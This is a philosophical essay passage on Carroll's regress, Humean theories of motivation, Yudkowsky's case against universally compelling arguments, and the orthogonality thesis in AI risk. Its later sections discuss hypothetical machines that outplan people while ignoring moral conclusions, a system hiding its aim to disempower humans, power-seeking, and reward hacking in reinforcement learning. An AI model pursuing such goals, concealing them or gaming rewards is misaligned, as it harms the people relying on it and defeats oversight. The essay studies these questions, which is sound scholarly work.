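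Besson rejects the argument and defends logical cognitivism, the view that knowing a logical principle is a cognitive state, as knowing a fact is. She disputes statement 2. Many philosophers assume that a principle can't guide what a person does if she explicitly represents it to herself, and Besson finds Simchen's earlier arguments against this assumption compelling. She also draws on ethics, where the idea that beliefs can't move people has always been controversial. Nagel and McDowell both denied it. Functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does, can include a connection with action in their definition of belief. Other philosophers hold that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts that has a special relation to action. If any of these views can explain how a moral belief moves people, a similar view may explain how a logical belief does.

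There is another reason to doubt that a favourable attitude would help the Tortoise. Suppose we make it approve of every inference by modus ponens. To approve of the inference to Z in particular, it must go from a general attitude to a single case, and Harry couldn't make a step like that with his ravens. Even if the Tortoise manages this, it could approve of the inference without making it, just as someone can approve of getting up early and still stay in bed.

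The expressivist can reply that the attitude just is a tendency to make such inferences, so nothing further has to happen. This would stop the regress, but a cognitivist can say that believing the rule, properly understood, includes the same tendency. Both accounts then include the disposition that the inference claim requires, and the regress gives us no reason to call it an attitude instead of a part of believing.

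### Calling the disposition a desire

Humeans can still accept everything that Nagel and Schueler say about the disposition that takes people from "I ought to help her" to helping her, and reply that this disposition *is* a desire, the desire to do what one ought. On this view, the walker who ran off lacked that desire, which a better man would have.

Whether this helps depends on what counts as a desire, as it did with the machine's fuzzle dynamic. If any disposition that leads from a belief to an action counts as a desire, then a man who helps old women across roads whenever he believes he ought to has a desire to do what he ought, even if he never feels any warmth, longing or satisfaction. No one could then act on a belief without a desire, but only because of how "desire" has been defined.

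Even this definition doesn't make the whole Humean theory true, because the theory also says that the desire is separate from the belief. An internalist will say that the man's disposition is part of believing that he ought to help. The definition also makes it hard to say why the disposition to reason by modus ponens isn't a desire, so most Humeans will want a narrower definition.

Pigden thinks that a desire for something underlies a range of dispositions, such as doing whatever one believes will bring it about and wanting any obstacles out of the way. Someone who wants to whistle while he works, for example, will take out his chewing gum first. We can apply the same test to a man who helps a woman across the road out of duty. If he wants to help her, he will look for another place to cross when the road is closed, and he will want a van that is blocking the kerb to move. If he does none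 of this, and only ever takes her arm when the thought "I ought to" occurs to him, he acts on his belief without having a desire in Pigden's sense. Pigden calls such behaviour psychologically weird and perhaps deeply irrational, but he doesn't think our concepts rule it out.

The machine beside the railway line would fail the test. Its arm moves when the pool contains "pulling the toddler off is fuzzle", but if a trolley is in the way, the arm won't push it aside unless someone has also labelled pushing the trolley fuzzle. So on Pigden's definition, the Humean theory is a claim about minds that could be false. To find out whether it is true of people, we would have to study how flexibly they pursue what they believe they ought to do, and Carroll's dialogue contains no evidence about that.

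If the dutiful man passes every test, he has a desire in Pigden's sense to get Mrs. Ganderhoot across, but we can still ask where it came from. PhilPapers' *desire and motivation*, an overview in an online index of philosophy, points out that some rationalists accept that a desire precedes every intentional action but say that a belief can produce that desire. Someone who believes that she is morally obliged to give $200 to Oxfam may come to want to give it because of that belief alone. These rationalists reject the Humean theory even though they agree that a desire is always present.

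Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends a version of the theory that rules this out. It holds that a person needs a desire and a suitable belief about means in order to act, and no other mental state, and that reasoning can change a person's desires only if one of its premises is a desire. On this view, the donor must already have wanted something, perhaps to do what is right, before she could reason her way to wanting to give the $200. The view is not true by definition, since the rationalists could be right about her.

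The regress does not support the second part of Sinhababu's theory, which says that reasoning to a new desire requires a desire among the premises. A donor could accept that she is obliged to give and still not come to want to, so if she does come to want to, something more than her belief is needed to explain it. But Carroll's puzzle shows that what takes a reasoner from premises to a conclusion need not be one of the premises. The donor may have started from an earlier desire, or she may simply be disposed to want what she believes she is obliged to do. We would have to look at how people actually deliberate to decide between these explanations, and many of Sinhababu's opponents look for counterexamples there too.

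## Whether any argument could compel every possible mind

Even if some people come to want what they believe they ought to do, with no earlier desire behind it, other minds might not. A universally compelling argument is one that every possible mind would accept, or act on, after understanding it. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (26 June 2008), posted five days before he wrote about the Tortoise, Yudkowsky denied that any exist. He gave two reasons, one about physical systems and one about the number of possible minds, and neither uses the regress.

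Yudkowsky's claim applies to arguments on every subject, including a proof that 7 is a prime number. It is broader than the earlier claim by David Lewis and Peter van Inwagen that philosophy has no "knockdown" arguments. *Knockdown Arguments* (Ballantyne, 2013) examines that earlier claim.

### The little grey man

Yudkowsky imagines a mind in which a certain transistor puts out +3 volts when the mind assents to an argument. He then imagines a second mind that is identical except for a trapdoor under the transistor. At the crucial moment, a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, so this mind doesn't assent. The builders put the grey man there, but anyone who thinks the argument would convince the second mind too has to imagine a little blue woman, whom nobody put there, appearing and strangling him. Yudkowsky concludes that compulsion is a property of the minds that process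 arguments, not of the arguments.

In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. When a mind accepts an argument, something physical happens in it.
2. For any system in which this happens, someone could in principle build another in which something else happens at that point.
3. The altered system is still a mind, and it has understood the argument.
4. So for any argument, there is a possible mind that understands it and doesn't accept it.

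The conclusion doesn't require a single mind that rejects everything. Each argument needs only its own grey man.

Someone who believes in a ghost in the machine will reject step 1. Yudkowsky thinks universal arguments owe much of their appeal to this picture, in which a reasonable core looks over the mind's program and overrules any part it finds mistaken. If minds are physical, steps 1 and 2 are hard to deny. We could easily change the toy machine that reasons by modus ponens so that it adds every conclusion except "the library stays shut".

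Step 3 is less secure. Suppose the grey man changes the voltage, but the rest of the mind still uses the conclusion in later reasoning and planning, as if it had assented. Then he has changed only the signal of assent. To produce real dissent, he has to change what the mind goes on to think, and the more he changes, the easier it is to say that the mind no longer understands the argument. Max Black would have said this immediately of a mind that rejected a plain modus ponens, but it is much less plausible when the argument has a disputed premise.

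The grey man can prevent action more easily than belief. He can block the connection between the mind's conclusions and its arm, leaving its reasoning alone. Such a mind understands and accepts the argument but still doesn't act. An internalist would object only if the conclusion were moral, and would then deny that the mind had sincerely accepted it.

### Two to the trillionth power

The counting argument comes from *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, which Yudkowsky had posted the day before. He considers all the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits (0s or 1s) or fewer. The number of such specifications is at least two to the trillionth power, which has about 300 billion digits. Each one is a chance for a claim about all such minds to be false, and for a claim about at least one of them to be true. So for any argument, there would seem to be some mind that doesn't accept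 it.

With enough possible minds, at least one would almost certainly reject the argument if each had some independent chance *p* of doing so. The probability that none of *N* minds rejects it would then be (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *N* is the number of minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, this is practically zero even when *p* is one in a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros). But if *p* is exactly zero, the probability is 1, however many minds there are. For example, it is true that no specification of a trillion bits or fewer contains more than a trillion 1s, even though this claim covers just as many cases.

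A large number of possible minds therefore doesn't show that a given kind of mind exists, unless we already know that the kind is possible. Anyone who believes in a universally compelling argument thinks that a mind which understands and rejects it is impossible. One reader of the post pointed out that almost every prime number is odd, but this gives nobody a reason to doubt that 2 is even. Yudkowsky himself claims only that the space contains minds with almost any "logically consistent" property. Another reader asked what he meant by a mind, which matters for counting them.

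The grey man is the better argument because it describes how to make a mind that dissents. The counting argument is more useful as a warning against people's tendency to predict what any mind would do by imagining what they would do in its place. Yudkowsky points out that human beings are a tiny part of the space of possible minds.

### Two minds and a barrel

Minds can also disagree without a trapdoor. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. It uses Laplace's rule of succession, under which the probability that the next ball is red, after *r* red balls in *n* draws, is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 5/7 in this case.

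The rule follows from Bayes's theorem, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, if the mind starts by treating every proportion of red as equally likely. Call the proportion *p*. The probability of drawing these five balls in this order is *p*⁴(1 − *p*), and averaging over all the proportions gives:

∫*p*⁵(1 − *p*) d*p* ÷ ∫*p*⁴(1 − *p*) d*p* = (1/42) ÷ (1/30) = 5/7

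Yudkowsky says that another mind could apply Bayes's theorem to the same draws and get 2/7 because it had a different prior (the probabilities it assigned before seeing any evidence). He doesn't specify that prior, but one that works is certainty that the barrel began with six red and six white balls and that nobody puts drawn balls back. After the five draws, two red and five white balls remain, so the probability that the next ball is red is 2/7.

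A third mind might believe that someone filled the barrel by tossing a coin for the colour of each ball. It would then learn nothing about the unseen balls from the ones it has seen.

| Belief about the barrel | Chance of red after 4 red, 1 white | Chance of red after 5 red, 1 white |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every proportion equally likely | 5/7 | 3/4 |
| Six red and six white, none put back | 2/7 | 1/6 |
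| A coin toss for each ball | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The five draws do little to show which of the first two minds is right. They had a probability of 1/30 under the first belief and 1/44 under the second. An observer who had thought the two beliefs equally likely would now give the first a probability of only 59%. A seventh red ball would settle the question for this observer. But the mind that was *certain* of six red balls couldn't use Bayes's theorem to change its view, because it would have to divide by zero.

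Unlike the Tortoise, all three minds draw conclusions. They revise their beliefs by the same theorem but start from different beliefs. Someone who saw the barrel being filled might bring the first two to agree without giving them a new rule. The barrel therefore illustrates a more ordinary case, where an argument fails to persuade because the listener doesn't share its starting assumptions.

Some philosophers have called this kind of reasoning arbitrary because it can't begin without a prior. Yudkowsky thinks they are imagining "an ideal philosophy student of perfect emptiness", who assumes nothing but would still be convinced by a good argument. He says that if we took away all of a mind's assumptions and all of its program, we would be left with a rock.

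### Logic, science and moral truth

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had refuted moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. In an online debate in November 2013, others pointed out that his argument applies equally to mathematics and science. A mind without modus ponens won't accept any proof, and no evidence would convince some possible minds that the Earth is more than ten thousand years old. The age of the Earth still isn't a matter of taste, so the mere possibility of a mind that no moral argument could persuade doesn't make morality a matter of taste either.

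This seems right and fits the 2008 post. Yudkowsky discusses "the sky is blue" alongside "murder is wrong", and concludes only that validity, rationality and objectivity can't depend on an argument that would persuade every physically possible mind.

A defender of the contrast between physics and ethics replied that people who hope for universally compelling arguments mean arguments that would convince any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind, not arguments that would convince a rock. Physics may have such arguments even if ethics doesn't. This becomes circular if "sane" just means "convinced by the arguments that convince us", but one participant avoided the circle by defining a sane mind as one that tends to form true beliefs from many different kinds of evidence.

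Another suggestion was to count only minds that can function in a moderately complicated world. A mind that doesn't want to die and believes that a certain poison will kill it, but concludes that it should drink the poison, will soon die. If we leave out minds like this, some arguments in logic and mathematics may compel all the rest.

But a mind can function well and still resist a particular argument. A machine that reasons by modus ponens about everything except library opening hours would make a few wasted trips to the library. People sometimes even benefit from ignoring good arguments, for instance when their salary depends on it. So the restriction excludes minds that reason badly about nearly everything, but it doesn't exclude a mind whose reasoning has one harmless exception.

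It also excludes less in ethics than in logic. One participant argued that anyone who lives among others, can hurt or be hurt by them, and has to share limited resources will need some kind of morality. Another answered that this is true only of someone with about as much power as an ordinary citizen. A machine that could make thousands of copies of itself, or outspend everyone else, might have no need to cooperate. Even a weak agent that keeps its promises because it fears reprisals isn't acting on the conclusion that it ought to keep them.

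Some moral philosophers, especially followers of Kant, mean something else by a compelling argument. They hold that every rational mind is *committed* to certain principles, whether or not it accepts them. The grey man is no objection to this view, because he changes what a mind accepts, not what it ought to accept. But people who live with a powerful machine need to know what it will do, and a commitment won't protect them if the machine ignores it.

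### Starting in the right place

If every mind has to start with some dynamics and some assumptions, it may have started with bad ones. Yudkowsky discusses this worry in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (8 July 2008). He admits that Bayes's theorem doesn't by itself tell us to expect the future to resemble the past. There could be minds that expect whatever has happened most often to stop happening. If asked why they keep using reasoning that always fails, they would reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!", since they would treat past failure as a reason to expect success.

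Yudkowsky recommends that we keep questioning our basic methods with our present minds, since we have no others. We can ask how often Occam's razor has worked, whether the universe looks like one in which it would work, and whether natural selection would have produced brains that reason roughly correctly. We have to use the razor and the other methods under examination to answer these questions. But he distinguishes using one's full intelligence to examine an assumption it depends on from declaring that nobody may examine that assumption.

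Yudkowsky needs a reason why this isn't ordinary circular reasoning. Suppose someone writes two sentences on a sheet of paper, "Everything on this sheet is true" and "A helium atom has a mass of 20 grams." If the first is true, so is the second, but nothing connects the sheet with any helium. Yudkowsky thinks we can explain how brains, by contrast, came to match the world, because natural selection would quickly have eliminated animals that expected the opposite of what usually happens.

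That explanation won't persuade the minds that reason the other way round, because they would judge it by their own methods. Yudkowsky doesn't expect it to, and says that a listener without modus ponens "might be out of luck". His answer explains how a mind with some false assumptions can correct them, but it doesn't prove that we started in the right place. He gives the example of religious believers who lose their faith. They notice, while they still believe, that nobody answers their prayers, so they don't have to empty their minds first. The mind that believed in the coin tosses couldn't correct itself this way, at least not by drawing more balls.

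A similar explanation is harder to give for moral beliefs. An animal that can't see a cliff is likely to fall off it, so natural selection favours eyes that show where the cliff is. Natural selection would also favour parents who value their children, but it would do so whether or not there are objective moral facts. A moral realist needs some other explanation of how people came to know such facts.

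### What the argument about AI risk needs

Yudkowsky wrote *No Universally Compelling Arguments* partly to counter the hope that a machine would discover what is right by itself. Some people thought they already knew the principle it would find. Others didn't claim to know, but hoped that an AI left free would arrive at virtue on its own. Yudkowsky says he was in the second group in 1996.

Such hopes may come naturally. According to *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (2026), people tend to infer from a machine's intelligence that it is morally competent and motivated. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) uses the term "natural alignment" for an AI coming to share our values by discovering them itself. She thinks this is possible, perhaps because moral realism is true, but that it would fail if people used those values to keep the AI under forced control.

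To reject these hopes, one doesn't need the sweeping claim about every argument and every possible mind. A mind that rejects modus ponens isn't much of a danger to anyone. The argument about AI risk needs something narrower:

1. People could build machines that are very good at predicting, planning and taking the means to their goals.
2. Some of these machines would have no disposition to act on moral conclusions, or only a weak one.
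3. Giving such a machine a moral argument won't make it act well, unless some other disposition that it already has leads it to.
4. So people can't rely on a machine's intelligence alone to make it act well.

Statement 3 is close to the action claim, and the regress supports it. Statement 2 is different, because it requires that a mind can have one disposition without another. A dangerous machine must have the disposition to take the means to its ends, which Nora lacked, but lack the disposition to do what it judges to be right. Paul is like this, since he catches his train but doesn't care about returning the wallet. The regress shows that neither disposition is a premise the mind accepts, but it doesn't show that a builder could install one without the other.

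*Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives a more direct argument. It describes a woman who can feed her family only by selling tiny titanium cubes. She doesn't find cubes interesting, but she is very good at working out how to make a lot of them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that another mind could have the same calculations "hooked right into the action system". It would make cubes without wanting money or anything else in return. It would keep going even though cubes are boring, just as the woman would while her family was hungry.

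The phrase "action system" recalls the fuzzle example of 2008. The cube-maker argument is stronger than the one about the grey man, who makes a mind dissent by interfering with it. The cube-maker reasons as well as the woman does. Yudkowsky and Soares say it could also pass a written ethics exam, since it could work out which action was morally best without the answer affecting what it did. They add that nobody can talk it into caring about happiness if it cares neither about happiness nor about anyone's arguments for caring about it. The second condition is important because a machine that did care about such arguments would have a disposition through which they could change it.

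The supplement also contains a dialogue between two intelligent birds whose species evolved to think a nest is correct only if it holds a prime number of stones. One bird says that "thirteen is correct" is a true answer to a question that birds are born asking. An alien could learn to calculate which nests are correct and still not want to build one. On this account, the alien need not be mistaken about nests, so no argument about nests would correct it.

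### Orthogonality without the Humean theory

Statement 2 looks easy to defend under the Humean theory, because a machine could learn every moral truth and, without a suitable desire, act on none of them. But the argument about AI risk doesn't need the Humean theory.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this point in defending what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, says that the Humean theory would support the thesis, but he describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do move people by themselves:

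- *A stronger desire.* The machine believes that it ought to spare the forest, and this belief gives it some motivation. But it has a standing desire for paperclips that is strong enough to win every time.
- *A missing belief.* The machine is extremely intelligent but never forms the kind of belief that would motivate it. It might know everything about what people *call* wrong without judging anything to be wrong.
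- *An alien design.* The machine searches for effective plans but has no states that clearly correspond to human beliefs or desires, so a theory about human beliefs tells us little about it.

Bostrom's appeal to a stronger desire works only if desires can outweigh moral beliefs. A belief that moves someone only a little is still a counterexample to the Humean theory, which holds that no belief moves anyone by itself, though some critics say that making moral beliefs this weak nearly restores that theory. A more serious difficulty is that moral beliefs might become irresistible once a mind understood them well enough. Bostrom would then have to appeal to a mind that lacks the relevant belief or has an alien design.

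Bostrom allows for moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. He says an agent might plan brilliantly but lack some other ability that full understanding requires. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Perhaps this man is irrational, but he could still be very good at scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* likewise reports that Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on the Humean theory.

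In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung considers an opposing argument from Olle Häggström. If there are objective moral truths, and people can know them, then a superintelligence, a machine vastly more intelligent than any human, would know them too. If internalism is also true, it would be motivated to act on them. In a 2020 survey of philosophers specialising in metaethics, 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

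Dung answers that internalism is a view about when to *call* something a moral judgement. Suppose a machine says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. A strong internalist would accept that this could happen and deny only that the machine was making a sincere moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting."

Häggström could reply that the machine then doesn't know an important truth, so it isn't a superintelligence. But if it can still outplan everyone, it is just as dangerous whatever we call it. To defend the hope that intelligence brings good behaviour, he would have to show that a machine couldn't become so good at planning without also making sincere moral judgements.

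### What developers will in fact build

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are likely to be built. Bostrom says in a footnote that it doesn't imply that developers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they chose, even if they knew how to make it intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the thesis isn't about which goals are easy or hard to instil.

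The wiki page *Orthogonality Thesis*, edited by Yudkowsky and others and last updated in February 2025, states the basic claim that there *can* be arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal. A stronger version adds that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal. Neither version is a prediction about what a particular way of training machines will produce. LessWrong's copy of the page ranks the arguments for the thesis roughly by age and by the strength of their conclusions. It puts the argument from the size of the space of possible minds first, as the oldest and the one with the weakest conclusion.

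Writers on AI don't always distinguish possibility from probability. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses some of them of defending the modest claim that intelligent machines *could* have bad goals, but relying on the much bolder claim that we should expect almost no relation between intelligence and goals. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares openly move from the claim that a superintelligence could in principle have any goal to the claim that, in practice, current methods can produce an enormous variety of goals that researchers find hard to predict or shape. This second claim may be true, but it needs evidence about training, and neither the Tortoise nor the grey man provides any.

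*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes more cautiously that making a machine intelligent doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or the objective moral good. If most possible goals would lead an agent to seek power, before anyone releases such a machine, we shouldn't be extremely confident that it won't seek power.

Evidence from existing models can bear on what developers will build, but it can't refute a claim about what is possible. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses decisions by machines in science fiction to study how robots and AI models should behave, reports data that appear to challenge the orthogonality thesis. But even if every capable model today behaved well, a capable model that behaved badly might still be possible. Companies train their models to behave, so their good behaviour may come from that training rather than from intelligence.

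*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes asking a language model to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against the old fear that a machine would take such an instruction literally, with disastrous results. It is much weaker evidence about what a machine would do, because the cube-maker could give the same answer. The paper acknowledges that a system that wanted to disempower people would have a reason not to tell them.

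Another objection is that intelligence and values develop together. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the story of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic, because the story treats an agent's knowledge and reasoning as completely separate from its values. In living things, knowledge developed to help them recognise what matters for their survival. Peter Railton has suggested something similar about morality. If a machine needs the same abilities to respond well to evidence and to moral considerations, it might be hard to remove its morality without damaging its intelligence.

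Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning isn't the same as wanting to act on it. A machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips may be able to see that this goal is worthless, but it has no reason to replace it, because doing so would mean fewer paperclips. He also points to reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards a system for certain results. Developers can reward almost anything, and systems have become very good at collecting meaningless rewards, for example by moving in circles in a video game. These systems are better evidence for statement 2 than a thought experiment, because people have actually built them.

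But being good at one video game takes much less ability than being good at nearly everything. Dung leaves open whether developers could use almost any reward to train a machine to solve a wide range of real problems. If they can't, very capable machines will be much more likely to have some goals than others. The more likely goals might be decent, if Railton is right about how the abilities develop, or they might just make learning easier.

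*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that alien motives would be a problem in a machine that pursued long-term goals as hard as it could, but argues that developers don't have to build machines like that. According to a Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, their case depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. Proving that no argument could compel every possible mind wouldn't answer any of these questions.
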